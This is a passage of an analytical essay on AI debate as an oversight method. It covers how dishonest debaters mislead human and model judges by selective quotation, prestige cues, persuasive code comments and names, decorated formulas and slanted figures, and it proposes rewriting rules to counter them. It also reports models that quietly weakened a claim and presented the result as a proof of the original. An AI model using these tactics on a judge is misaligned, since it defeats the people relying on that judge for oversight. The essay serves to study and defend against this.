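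| The correct answer required large inferences beyond the text | 4% | 14% |
| The judge trusted the incorrect consultant without plausible evidence | 14% | – |

Consultants arguing for the wrong answer misled judges by quoting passages that seemed to support it and leaving out those that would have refuted it. They rarely invented quotations. Judges could ask for contrary evidence but often failed to get it, and then could not tell an honest consultant with nothing to disclose from a dishonest one who was hiding something.

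An opponent who has read the story can supply the missing passage without being asked. This is a large part of what debate adds, but it works only if the opponent finds the right passage. In about 40 of the failed debates, the correct debater didn't find it. Often the story contained a sentence that clearly proved the answer or refuted the other side, but the debater quoted something weaker or repeated a quotation from an earlier round. The 67% may be somewhat too high, because a researcher who already knows the answer and the verdict can spot a decisive sentence more easily.

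The way Khan and colleagues optimised their debaters may have contributed to the problem. The model that selected the most persuasive version of each argument couldn't read the story, so it could compare the quotations it was given but couldn't tell when the story contained a better one. More rounds didn't solve the problem either. In debates of up to six rounds, model judges were most accurate after one or two.

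Having an opponent also helps outside fiction. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) asked 68 people to judge factual claims about COVID-19. The AI advisers received reference material and had to cite it. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy in consultancy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. In the 140 consultancy sessions where the judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, the judge kept the right answer only 49.3% of the time. The experiment didn't separate the effect of the citations from that of the arguments, so it supports having an opponent more than any rule about sources.

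### How much quoting is enough

Even perfect debaters can leave the judge with the wrong impression if they can quote only a little. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, modelled debates in which every statement is true and the players choose only which facts to reveal. In the simplest case, the facts are independent pieces of evidence. Each has a strength

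ev = log [P(fact | answer A is right) / P(fact | answer B is right)]

and the judge adds up the strengths:

final log-odds of A = prior log-odds + strength of the facts revealed for A − strength of the facts revealed for B

Suppose a story contains ten passages that favour A and two that favour B. Each passage doubles the odds of the answer it favours, and the judge starts at even odds. A reader of the whole story would end at 2¹⁰⁻² = 256 to 1 for A. The judge's conclusion depends on how many passages each debater may quote:

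| Quotations allowed | Judge's odds for A |
| --- | --- |
| B's side alone quotes 2 | 1 to 4 |
| Each side quotes 2 | 1 to 1 |
| Each side quotes 5 | 8 to 1 |
| Each side quotes 10 | 256 to 1 |

When each debater gives two quotations, the debate looks like a tie, because B's debater has used all of its evidence and A's only a fifth. This assumes, as Kovařík and Carey do, that the judge ignores how the debaters selected the facts. A more sophisticated judge would realise that a debater who offers only two weak quotations from a 7,000-token story probably had nothing better, but can't infer this if the debater has reached the quotation limit.

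If an answer is right only when several facts all hold, the honest debater has to show every one of them, while the dishonest debater can just leave them out. Kovařík and Carey proved that a debate with N rounds reaches the truth if the question depends on at most N facts and both sides play optimally. With N + 1 facts, the error can be as large as possible. A dishonest debater can also stall by revealing a true but misleading fact that takes the opponent several turns to explain. Truncated quotations are well suited to this because a five-word excerpt such as "Do not install this update" takes many more words to explain.

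### Context, counter-quotation and length

The easiest remedy is for the matching program to print each quotation within its full sentence, along with the sentences before and after it. In the release notes example, this exposes the truncation, the splice and the wrong speaker, and shows that the developers blamed the tester's network. For the selective quotation, the judge would learn that the rise was only 1 ms, but not that the previous version lost data, because the source mentions that two sentences away. No fixed number of surrounding sentences will catch everything, since the crucial qualification in a scientific paper may come ten pages later.

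The evidence cards used in college debate could be adapted for this purpose. As Wu and colleagues describe it, a card keeps the full extract, with the key points underlined and only the words to be read aloud highlighted. A judge's screen could likewise show the debater's chosen words in black and the rest of the extract in grey. The surrounding text shouldn't count towards the debater's word limit, or honest debaters who include context would have fewer words left for their arguments. It should also look separate from the argument, because Khan and colleagues found that model judges favoured longer arguments even when they were worse.

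A right of counter-quotation would cover relevant passages outside the window. Whenever a debater quotes a source, the opponent could attach one more passage from it, and the program would print that passage directly below the quotation. For the selective quotation above, the opponent would attach the sentence about lost data. To prevent stalling, the attached passage shouldn't count toward the opponent's word limit.

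The counter-quotation should appear with the quotation, not a round later, because false impressions can outlast their correction. Lewandowsky and colleagues (2012), in *Misinformation and Its Correction*, discuss an advertising campaign that corrected the claim that the mouthwash Listerine helps against colds. After the campaign, 42% of Listerine users still believed the company promoted it as an effective cold remedy. Years of advertising are very different from one round of a debate, but printing both passages together has no downside.

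The judge can also learn something when an opponent could reply with a quotation but doesn't. In a variant of the pixel game that used a photograph, Irving and colleagues let each debater reveal a single pixel. If one debater lied about a pixel's colour, the other could reveal it and win, so not revealing it amounted to accepting the claim. Not replying with a quotation would be a weaker sign of acceptance, because the correct debaters in Khan and colleagues' experiment often overlooked the best passage.

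Limiting the length of quotations can make them more misleading. Fallacy Files' *Quoting Out of Context* points out that the shorter a passage is, the more its meaning depends on what surrounds it. A limit of ten words per quotation would encourage truncation and give honest debaters an excuse for it. A minimum of one complete sentence is better, with an exception for very long sentences. Limits on the number of quotations favour whichever side has less evidence, as the odds above show. If a limit is needed to save the judge's time, it should be high enough for the side with more evidence to show that it has more.

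Under these rules, showing a quotation's context takes priority because it is automatic and doesn't depend on a skilled opponent. Counter-quotation should supplement it. Neither removes the quotation's emotional wording, but both make it more likely that the judge reads "catastrophe" next to the explanation.

### The pointer and the prestige

A citation is a pointer to where the judge can check a claim. It also carries prestige, because it shows who made the claim, when, and in which journal or at which institution, and the judge may accept the claim for those reasons without checking anything.

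A citation like "Ortiz (2021, p. 14)" mostly tells readers where to find the source. One reproduced in Wu and colleagues' rating guide carries far more prestige because it introduces its author as "a trained United Nations Missions Observer" who took part in EU and NATO missions. In their sample, 70% of the students' cards relied on an expert's authority, but only 27% came from peer-reviewed work.

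Signs of authority can sway model judges. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), judges compared two answers to everyday questions, each labelled with its source. GPT-4o chose the first answer 18 percentage points more often when it was labelled "Expert" and the other "Unknown" than when the labels were swapped. For "Human" and "Unknown", the difference was 7 points. Dates can also sway judges. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), GPT-4o's preference shifted by 16 points towards creative writing labelled as new (2025) over writing labelled as old (1950), while a Gemini model's shifted by only 4. The judges' written explanations rarely mentioned the dates, so reading a judge's reasons won't reliably reveal this kind of bias.

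Checking the facts may not protect a judge either. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes two judges that used software tools to inspect a database transfer. Both confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived, but the judge that had also received a false assessment attributed to an expert scored the work 0.70 and failed it, while the other scored it 0.99.

Tests of references themselves have given less consistent results than tests of these labels. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) reviews a 2024 study by Chen and colleagues, which found that human and model judges were vulnerable to authority cues such as invented references. By contrast, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) gave models pairs of web paragraphs that supported opposite answers, and found that the models chose mainly by how relevant a paragraph was to the question and largely ignored whether it contained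 scientific references. A reference inside a paragraph may be easier to overlook than a label attached to a whole answer, because it is one detail among many. A debater who can train against the judge would learn which kind of cue works.

*Grounded but Not Immune* reviews research in which appeals to authority raised scores even when the prompt warned the judge against them. This favours removing signs of prestige before the judge reads the argument over telling the judge to disregard them.

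### Neutral source identifiers

To remove the prestige and keep the pointer, the program can replace each citation with a neutral identifier such as "Source 2, p. 14". The judge can no longer assess the source by its name, so the program has to do some of the checking:

1. Look the work up in a catalogue, and confirm that the author, year and title belong together and that the page exists.
2. Retrieve the cited passage.
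3. Give a separate model the claim and the passage, without the author's name, and ask whether the passage supports the claim, supports part of it, contradicts it or doesn't address it.
4. Print the identifier with the result and the passage.

The third step matters most. Suppose the update added a 1 ms delay, and the debater cites page 14 of Ortiz to show that users notice "such delays". The work and the page both exist, so the citation passes the first check. But the page reports that users notice delays of 100 ms or more, which doesn't support the debater's claim. The model in step 3 can also make mistakes, so the judge should see the passage as well as the model's answer. If the program can't obtain the work, it should report that the claim is unchecked.

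Each work should have the same identifier in both debaters' arguments. The judge can then see when three impressive-looking citations lead to a single article, or when the two sides are interpreting the same source differently. The program keeps the full references in a table so anyone auditing the debate can look them up.

A serious objection to all this is that the quality of a source is evidence. If two sources disagree about a drug, a judge has good reason to trust a large randomised trial over a press release from the manufacturer. A rewriter that called them Source 1 and Source 2 wouldn't be neutral, because it would make them look equal and so help the debater with the worse source.

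The program can meet most of the objection by stating, in the same short form for every work, the facts that make a source reliable: the type of source, the method, the number of people or cases studied, whether other experts reviewed it, who paid for it, and whether the publisher has retracted it. "Randomised trial, 4,000 patients, peer-reviewed, public funding" gives the judge better reasons than the name of a famous journal. The form should include the date when the subject changes quickly, as software does, despite the evidence that judges overvalue recent work. Debaters could still argue about these facts, for example by saying that a trial measured the wrong outcome.

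The short form would lose some information. A respected journal rejects many bad papers for reasons that no short form can capture, and an author's record of careful work is a reason to believe the next result. But a debater rewarded for winning will choose the most prestigious source that can be made to fit, so prestige becomes less informative once it helps to win debates. Researchers could test which effect is larger by running the same debates with full citations, with bare identifiers, and with identifiers plus the short form. They would need to include enough cases where the wrong side has the more famous source.

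Until someone does that, identifiers with the short form seem the best default for model judges, with two exceptions. The name has to stay when the identity of the source is in dispute, as when the question is what a particular court decided. Quotations can also reveal who is speaking. For example, a passage that begins "At the World Health Organization, we" identifies its source whatever the program prints beside it.

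## Persuasion inside equations and code

Deleting comments would remove the boast "elegant, bulletproof, never fails", but a debater has other places to put persuasive words. Suppose the debater in the web service debate next quotes the whole function around the old line:

```python
def bulletproof_flush(n, safe_limit):
    """Battle-tested. Never loses a request."""
    # n counts requests, not bytes

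    if n >= safe_limit:
        log("Service protected")
        flush()
```

The buffer would empty at exactly the same moments if the debater changed any of these parts:

| Part | In the function | Effect when the program runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comment | "n counts requests, not bytes" | None |
| Documentation string (a description under a function's first line) | "Battle-tested. Never loses a request." | None here, although Python stores it and some tools read it |
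| Names | `bulletproof_flush`, `safe_limit` | None, as long as every use of a name changes with it |
| Printed message | "Service protected" | The words appear in a log |
| Layout | the blank line | None, although Python does use indentation to group statements |

### How far these parts sway model judges

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, measured how such parts affect six model judges. They took 200 programming contest problems for each of five languages (C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go), with one correct and one wrong human-written solution per problem. They deleted all the original comments, then added one device at a time, none of which changed what the program computes, and asked the judge whether the program did its task. The table shows how often two of the judges accepted Python programs as correct.

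| Added to the program | GPT-4o, correct programs | GPT-4o, wrong programs | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, correct programs | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrong programs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 84.7% | 36.9% | 64.2% | 19.3% |
| A comment declaring the code correct | 92.2% | 49.0% | 82.8% | 34.7% |
| A comment implying an expert author | 84.6% | 39.2% | 63.2% | 18.7% |
| A comment implying a beginner | 79.6% | 29.0% | 53.2% | 13.2% |
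| Comments that misdescribe the code | 60.5% | 17.5% | 48.7% | 14.5% |
| Random 24-letter variable names | 87.3% | 44.6% | 73.0% | 31.0% |
| One function that the program never uses | 77.7% | 32.8% | 60.7% | 19.8% |

The words "correct code" raised the share of wrong programs that GPT-4o accepted by 12 percentage points. Comments that misdescribed the code reduced accuracy on correct programs the most, which matters when a debater can add comments while reproducing the opponent's code. Across all judges and languages, these comments changed accuracy by 15.3 points on average, compared with 5.6 for the beginner's comment, 4.3 for random names and 3.1 for the unused function. Language made almost no difference.

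Larger models weren't reliably more resistant. Comments that misdescribed the code shifted GPT-4o by 20.8 points and GPT-4o-mini by 16.1, and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 by 19.1 points and the 8-billion version by 11.7. Adding one unused function had a weak effect, but adding more strengthened it. Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 53% of the wrong Python programs when they contained eight unused functions, up from 36.5% with none.

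Moon and colleagues tried to protect Gemini 2.0 Flash by prompting it to generate test cases before giving a verdict. This roughly halved the average shift on wrong programs, from 8.4 points to 4.1, but reduced the shift on correct ones only from 5.2 to 4.2. Accuracy on the unaltered programs fell from 71.6% to 66.8%.

These judges are now old, but *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) found similar weaknesses in two small open models and a GPT model. The study left the code unchanged and put short notes beside it, for example that one of two answers followed an expert handbook or came from a well-known model. The notes tended to raise accuracy when they favoured the better answer and lower it when they favoured the worse one. The GPT model's largest drop was in choosing between two sets of unit tests, where a note about "rich formatting and engaging trivia" cut its accuracy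 from 77.5% to 62.5%.

Newer models may also make the opposite error and reject correct code. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) describes a test by Mahmud in which twelve current models reviewed correct and faulty modules in Verilog, a language for designing circuits. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty modules, but they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. If debate judges behave like this, a boast is less likely to get bad code accepted, and a comment that casts doubt on good code could do more harm.

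Some evidence suggests that style matters less in technical work. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, had two models grade answers rewritten with slang, grammatical errors or non-native phrasing. Slang lowered essay scores by up to 1.9 points out of ten, while programming scores hardly changed and only one of the six mathematics comparisons was statistically significant. However, nearly all the answers were good, and both models gave most of the mathematics answers close to full marks. The experiment therefore can't show whether style would make a grader accept a wrong answer, which is what a dishonest debater needs.

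Names can mislead a model about what a program does. In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) replaced the variable and function names in programs with names from unrelated ones. The models often described the code in terms that fitted the borrowed names. Neither prompting nor fine-tuning removed the problem, although names mattered less when the surrounding code made the answer plain. The models were older ones, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini.

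### A canonical form for code

A program can remove all of these devices before the judge reads the code:

1. Store the original text, and parse it into its tree of operations.
2. Remove comments and documentation strings, and save them in a list.
3. Rename each variable and function that the excerpt defines, changing every use of it. Leave names that come from elsewhere, such as `flush`.
4. Replace the words of printed messages with numbered labels.
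5. Print the code in one standard layout.
6. Parse the printed version, and confirm that its tree matches the original apart from the recorded changes.

If T is the original tree without its documentation strings, T′ is the tree of the printed version, and ρ is the table of replacements, the last step tests whether

T′ = ρ(T)

The table must give different variables different names, and it mustn't reuse a name that already means something else. If it turned both `n` and `safe_limit` into `var1`, the condition would become `var1 >= var1`, which is always true. Shen and colleagues checked their renamed programs for similar problems. They also left out cases where a name affects how a program behaves, such as when the program looks up a function by name while running.

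The debater's original one-line excerpt defines no names, so the procedure removes only the comment and puts `flush()` on its own line. The longer function becomes:

```python
def func1(var1, var2):
    if var1 >= var2:
        log("[message 1]")
        flush()
```

The rewriter has to make the same replacements in the prose, or an argument about `safe_limit` will refer to something the judge can't find. Anyone running the code should use the stored original, because other programs may depend on its names or messages.

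### What the judge loses

Names and comments also help a reader understand code. Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, asked GPT-4o to summarise a Python version of the game Minesweeper. GPT-4o recognised the game when the code had its original names, but without them it described the code line by line and never identified the game. Across a collection of such programs, its summaries scored 87.3 out of 100 with names and 58.7 without. On contest programs, where most variable names are only one or two letters long, the score fell only from 73.4 to 70.1. Removing names also lowered accuracy at predicting a program's output, a task that shouldn't require meaningful names, from 85.7% to 76.1% on one collection and from 85.4% to 71.2% on another.

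Recent models have the same difficulty. Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol real software with a known security flaw. It found the flaw in 63.3% of attempts on the original code, 53.3% after the researchers removed the comments, and 30.0% after they renamed the variables. A model had chosen the new names and some were misleading, so neutral placeholders might do less harm. Still, a judge looking for a bug would probably do worse with `var1` and `var2` than with the original names.

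It would be better to replace only the loaded names, and to replace them with plain descriptions:

```python
def flush_at_limit(n, limit):
    if n >= limit:
        log("[message 1]")
        flush()
```

The tree check works equally well with these names, but it can't detect an inaccurate one. A trusted model would have to choose the names, and both debaters should be able to object. Some evidence suggests a model could do this well. When Zhu and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol how they had altered the code and let it rewrite the code first, it regained an average of 25.9 percentage points on simple alterations such as renaming.

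Comments need different treatment because some contain facts that the code doesn't. For example, only the comment reveals that `n` counts requests, and comparing `n` with a limit in bytes would be a bug. Another comment might state a precondition, such as that no other process may write to the buffer during the call. The program should give the saved comments and documentation strings to the rewriter, which can move their claims into the prose: "According to the debater, n counts requests, not bytes, and the function never loses a request." This removes the praise in "battle-tested" and leaves claims that the opponent can dispute. Zhao and colleagues' results show why the rewriter has to restyle these claims instead of printing them unchanged beside the code.

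Some comments are instructions to tools. In Go, a comment that begins with `//go:build` determines whether the compiler includes the file. In Python, a comment at the top of a file can set the character encoding. The program needs a list of such comments for each language and should leave them where they are.

The structure of code can also mislead, and cleaning up the words doesn't change it. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent located a flaw in one version of the networking library Mongoose but missed it in the next, where the developers had separated two function calls without changing the library's behavior. A debater could hide an error in this way, and no canonical form can undo every such change, because no procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave the same. To check equivalence, Zhu and colleagues had to rely on existing tests and inputs collected over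 48 hours of automated testing, which they acknowledge doesn't guarantee it.

The opponent can get around the problem by naming an input for which the code gives a wrong result. A program can then run the code on that input, and the code's comments and names won't affect the result. Without such a test, the judge may not check the criticism. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, where judges could see the code, a critic greatly improved verdicts on programming problems for one pair of models but had no effect for two others. In those two, the critic was about as good as the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism instead of checking it.

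### Decorated formulas and needless mathematics

Formulas contain fewer words than code, but they have room for similar tricks. The debater in the example could replace Little's law with this:

> L_crisis = λ · W_broken, so clearly **[boxed]** L_crisis ≫ L_healthy

| Device | In the formula | Treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Words inside the formula | "clearly" | Move them into the prose, where the house style removes them. |
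| A box around the result | the boxed comparison | Remove the box. |
| Suggestive symbols | L_crisis, W_broken | Use L₂ and W₂, and define them as the values after the update. |
| A skipped step | "so" | Ask for the missing step. |
| An exaggerated relation | ≫, which means "much greater than" | Leave it for the opponent to attack. |

The rewriter should keep the ≫ in the last row. It is hard to defend, since response time rose by only 2.5%, but replacing it with > would turn a bad claim into a good one. The box is different because it makes no claim. Models learn to box their final answers so that grading software can find them. A model judge might therefore treat a boxed line as settled, though this is only a guess.

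A debater can also add mathematics that does no work. Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to rate the quality of research from two published abstracts, one about food sharing and one about the job prospects of former prisoners. To one of the two, chosen at random, Eriksson added a sentence with an equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times. The equation made no sense in either abstract, but on a scale from 0 to 100 it raised the average rating:

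| Field of the reader's degree | Readers | Average advantage of the abstract with the equation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics, science or technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities or social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 |

The advantage was statistically significant for the last two fields and overall. Eriksson's explanation is that readers without mathematical training can't assess the equation, though readers in different fields also differ in other ways. If the explanation is right, debate is especially vulnerable to this effect, because its judges are supposed to know less than the debaters.

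Model judges are also too generous towards mathematical writing, though its appearance is less clearly the cause. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared seven model judges with 48 human experts on more than 1,300 proofs written by models. Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2% of the proofs, while the experts passed 67.7%. Its scores also rose slightly with the density of LaTeX markup in a proof (a correlation of 0.157), as did those of Qwen 2.5 Max (0.169). GPT-5.2 Pro showed no such pattern. These correlations account for less than 3% of the variation in scores, and they may arise because better proofs contain more formulas.

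The nearest thing to a neutral rewriter for mathematics comes from MathArena, a platform that tests models on mathematical problems. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite every proof from a 2026 olympiad into one format before three model judges graded it. Gemini was told to remove redundancies and use formal language and proper LaTeX while preserving the mathematics. The researchers checked by hand that it did so reliably, which is encouraging for debate.

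Even with the uniform format, some judges were inaccurate. Human reviewers gave Claude Opus 4.6's proofs 47.0% of the available marks. GPT-5.4 gave them the same score, but Gemini 3.1 Pro gave them 66.1%, and Claude Opus 4.6 gave its own proofs 58.9%. The human reviewers could see the judges' explanations, which may have brought the grades closer together. Dekoninck and colleagues don't report grades for the same proofs without rewriting, so nobody can tell how much the rewriting helped.

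Debaters could be required to say what each symbol in a formula stands for and to use the formula later in the argument. This rule would catch Eriksson's equation, whose symbols corresponded to nothing in the abstracts. It wouldn't catch a formula that is relevant but needlessly difficult. In that case the rewriter can add a plain sentence after the formula, such as "this means that the backlog grows in proportion to response time", and let both debaters check it.

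### Canonical forms for formulas

A program can remove most of a formula's decoration without changing its mathematics. It removes boxes, colours and words, gives each quantity one symbol throughout the debate, and prints every formula in the same notation. As with code, it can then check that the formula's syntax tree is unchanged apart from the symbols.

Recognising that two differently built formulas are equal is harder. For polynomials, a program can expand both and compare the terms, which shows that (x + 1)² equals x² + 2x + 1. But in 1968 the mathematician Daniel Richardson proved that no procedure can decide equality for all formulas in a fairly ordinary class that includes sines, exponentials and absolute values. Software can confirm many equalities in this class, but it will sometimes fail to reach an answer.

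Practical problems start well before that limit. MathArena used to compare models' answers with the correct ones using SymPy, a Python package for algebra. Harder problems required more and more manual correction, so in August 2026 Dekoninck and colleagues replaced SymPy with a model that compares the two answers. On earlier problems, the model's verdicts were right for 99.65% of responses. That is accurate enough for grading, but a debate can fall back on exact match when the software can't determine whether two expressions are equivalent.

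Even a correct simplification can remove the step that the debaters disagree about. Let the subscripts 1 and 2 mean before and after the update. The debater's argument about the backlog is then:

L₂ / L₁ = λ₂W₂ / λ₁W₁ = W₂ / W₁ = 41.0 / 40.0 = 1.025

The second equals sign requires λ₂ = λ₁, meaning that requests arrive at the same rate as before. The opponent might reply that some users send fewer requests when a service slows down. If total requests fell by 2.5%, the backlog would hardly change. An algebra program given a single symbol λ for both rates would cancel it and print L₂ / L₁ = 1.025, and the judge would never see the assumption.

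The house style should therefore standardise each line separately and never merge lines or cancel terms. A program can check each step and print the conditions it depends on, here "assumes λ₂ = λ₁". If the program can't confirm a step, it should mark that step as unchecked, not as wrong. These labels also help the judge spot skipped steps, where the debater moved from one line to another without a reason the program could verify.

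### What a proof checker changes

Debaters can avoid most of these problems by writing a proof in a language such as Lean, in which a computer checks every step. Once Lean accepts the proof, the judge doesn't have to read it, so its style no longer matters and the rewriter can leave it alone. But Lean checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement, so somebody still has to check that the statement means what the debater claims.

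The argument about the backlog shows the difference. A debater could have Lean check this statement:

```lean
theorem update_broke_service (rate w1 w2 : ℝ) (h : rate ≠ 0) :
    (rate * w2) / (rate * w1) = w2 / w1
```

The statement is true and easy to prove. It establishes that if the arrival rate is nonzero and the same before and after the update, the backlog grows in proportion to response time. The disputed assumption is now built into the notation, because one variable, `rate`, stands for both arrival rates. The theorem doesn't show that the service broke, although its name suggests it does. The program should therefore convert the statement to the canonical form for code, even though the proof doesn't need this step.

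Definitions can also differ from ordinary usage. In Lean's mathematical library, any number divided by zero equals zero, so the theorem holds even when `w1` is zero and the ratio would normally be undefined. This does no harm here, but in another debate a claim could be provable only because of such a convention.

MathArena's ArXivLean benchmark shows how much care it takes to match a formal statement to the original claim. It asks models to prove recent research results in Lean, for example that there are infinitely many essentially different ways for 840 equal spheres to touch a central one in 12 dimensions. For the September 2026 edition, GPT-6 Astra helped turn results from papers into 53 formal statements. A researcher experienced in Lean then checked whether each statement matched the paper's claim. When a model submits a proof, a tool called Comparator checks that the model hasn't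 changed the statement's meaning.

Both safeguards would be useful in debate, where a debater gains by proving something slightly easier than the claim. Dekoninck and colleagues saw this in proofs written in ordinary prose when they asked models to prove false statements. Some models added an assumption or reinterpreted a concept, called the change "standard", and presented the result as a proof of the original statement.

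A debate should fix the formal statement before either side offers a proof. The debater proposes the statement, a trusted model translates it back into plain language with every assumption listed, and the opponent can object that it is too weak or means something other than the claim. The judge then compares the translation with the claim, which is much easier than following a proof. Finally, the program runs Lean on the proof and checks that the debater hasn't added the conclusion as an axiom or used `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

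Few debates will consist mainly of claims that Lean can check. No formal proof can settle whether the team should keep the update, since that depends on how much a millisecond matters to users. Even in pure mathematics, Claude Opus 5.5 got the best score on the September problems with 47.2%, even though the reviewer had kept only statements whose proofs seemed reasonable to formalise. The judge should give credit for a checked proof but shouldn't treat the lack of one as evidence against a claim.

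## Persuasion inside exact figures

A figure has no comments or boxes that a program could remove, but a debater can slant it while copying every digit correctly. Suppose a drug reduces the yearly risk of an illness from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000. A debater could accurately report this result in any of these ways:

| What the debater chooses | Wording |
| --- | --- |
| Relative change | The drug halves the risk. |
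| Absolute change | The risk falls by 0.01 percentage points. |
| Number of people | If 10,000 people take the drug for a year, it spares one of them. |
| Baseline | People who don't take the drug run a 100% higher risk. |
| Outcome | The chance of staying well rises from 99.98% to 99.99%. |
| Time span | Over ten years, the drug spares about one person in 1,000. |
| Total | In a country of 50 million people, the drug would prevent 5,000 cases a year. |
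| Digits | The drug cuts the risk by 50.00%. |

The arithmetic in the last version is correct, but the figure could be very misleading. If the numbers come from a trial with 10,000 people in each group, "50.00%" means one case in the drug group and two in the other. Even if the drug did nothing, three cases would split at least this favourably half the time.

If p₀ is the risk without the drug and p₁ the risk with it, the three standard measures are:

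relative reduction = (p₀ − p₁) / p₀ = 50%

absolute reduction = p₀ − p₁ = 0.01 percentage points

number needed to treat = 1 / (p₀ − p₁) = 10,000

A fall from 2 in 10 to 1 in 10 is also a 50% relative reduction, but it spares one person in ten. A program given both risks can calculate all three measures, but if it is given only the relative reduction, it can't calculate the other two.

### How people respond to formats and digits

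The best evidence on people comes from medicine. Cochrane's *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information* summarises a 2011 review by Akl, Oxman and colleagues, which pooled 35 studies that showed health professionals or consumers the same risks in different formats. The table gives the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much individual answers vary. Positive numbers favour the format named first.

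| Comparison | Seemed larger | More persuasive | Better understood |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relative against absolute reduction | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.02 |
| Relative reduction against number needed to treat | 1.15 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Absolute reduction against number needed to treat | 0.79 | 0.05 | 0.42 |

If answers follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.66 means the average reader of the relative version was more persuaded than about three-quarters of readers of the absolute version. Professionals were no more resistant than consumers. The reviewers rated the evidence moderate in quality, and none of the comparisons measured what people went on to do.

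In the experiment reported in *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well might be better*, general practitioners imagined being a 55-year-old woman. When told that medication would reduce the ten-year risk of cardiovascular death by 50%, 68% said they would take it. When told that it would raise the chance of avoiding such a death from 98% to 99%, only 18% did. The second description both gives the actual levels and refers to avoiding death, so the experiment can't show which change mattered more.

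People can also misread a risk by paying too much attention to the number of cases and too little to the number of people. *Cognitive Reflection, Decision Biases, and Response Times* describes an experiment by Denes-Raj and Epstein in which most people chose an 8 in 100 chance of winning over a 1 in 10 chance, although the second was better. The same error, called ratio bias or denominator neglect, affects judgements of treatments. In a study described in *Using Visual Aids to Improve Communication of Risks about Health*, 5 of 100 treated patients died, compared with 80 of 800 untreated ones. The treatment halved the risk, but 5 against 80 looks like a fall of 94%. Among participants who were poor with numbers, 71% overestimated the benefit, compared with 25% of those who were good with numbers.

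The evidence on whether extra digits persuade people is mixed. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* describes a price-guessing game in which volunteers preferred advisers who suggested figures such as $63 to those who suggested $60. Zhang and Schwarz (2013), in *The power of precise numbers*, found that $29.75 influenced people's estimates more than $30 did, but only if the number was relevant to the task and came from a human. Human judges who know that the debaters are AI systems might therefore give precise figures less credit, though people were much less used to conversing with machines in 2013. *Risk Estimates From an Online Risk Calculator Are More Believable* found that people believed whole-number risks more than risks with decimals. A debater can't count on extra digits to impress a person, but adding them takes little effort.

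### How models respond

Wording also affects models' advice. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 240 decisions about health, money, careers and legal rights. Each decision had two versions, one stating the chance of success (such as 60%) and the other the chance of failure (40%). The models could answer yes, no or uncertain. The answer changed between versions in 32.4% of cases, ranging from about 22% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63% for GPT-4o-mini. It switched between yes and no in only 0.63% of cases. The most common change was from uncertain when the model read about success to no when it read about failure. A debate judge usually has to choose a side, so the experiment doesn't show how many verdicts would change.

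In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) found larger effects when models chose between a safe option and a risky one. With no further information about the options, the six models chose the safe one 27 to 79 percentage points less often when the wording emphasised losses instead of gains.

Other tests found no effect or the opposite effect. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) had models answer as particular people would. The DeepSeek models showed no framing effect, and none of the models neglected denominators. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026), seven models moved in the opposite direction from people when framing changed, and additional reasoning didn't reliably reduce any model's biases. The tasks differ too much for a simple explanation. But if the direction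 of the bias varies between models and tasks, telling every judge to discount loss wording can't correct for it.

Showing both versions works whichever way a model is biased. When Zhang, Cui and colleagues stated the chances of success and failure together, the rate at which three models changed their answers fell from 34.2% to 6.7%, about the same as when the models were asked the same question again (7.1%). Telling the models to look past the wording only reduced the rate to 22.8%. This is the best evidence for having a program standardise figures before the judge reads them, though consistent advice can still be wrong.

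Irrelevant numbers can influence a model too. In Kraishan's tests, anchoring (a pull toward a number mentioned earlier) was the only one of six biases that ran in the same direction as in humans. Zhang and Ma found hardly any anchoring, but their models often knew the correct answer, such as the number of African countries. A debate judge is less likely to know the correct answer. Asking models to restate every number before answering reduced anchoring on all five of Kraishan's items, but five items are too few for statistical significance (p = 0.057). The instruction takes one line, so it would be easy to test on judges.

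*Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) came closest to testing whether precise figures sway a judge. Six models read a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a number, then gave their own estimate. One source sometimes described a sound method and added either valid statistics or impossible ones, such as a margin of error far too narrow for a sample of 2,400. The impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as the valid ones. When shown the claim alone, the models identified the impossible margin at least 95% of the time. In the chat, the five models whose reasoning was visible questioned it in only 12% to 29% of cases, and often relied on the source anyway.

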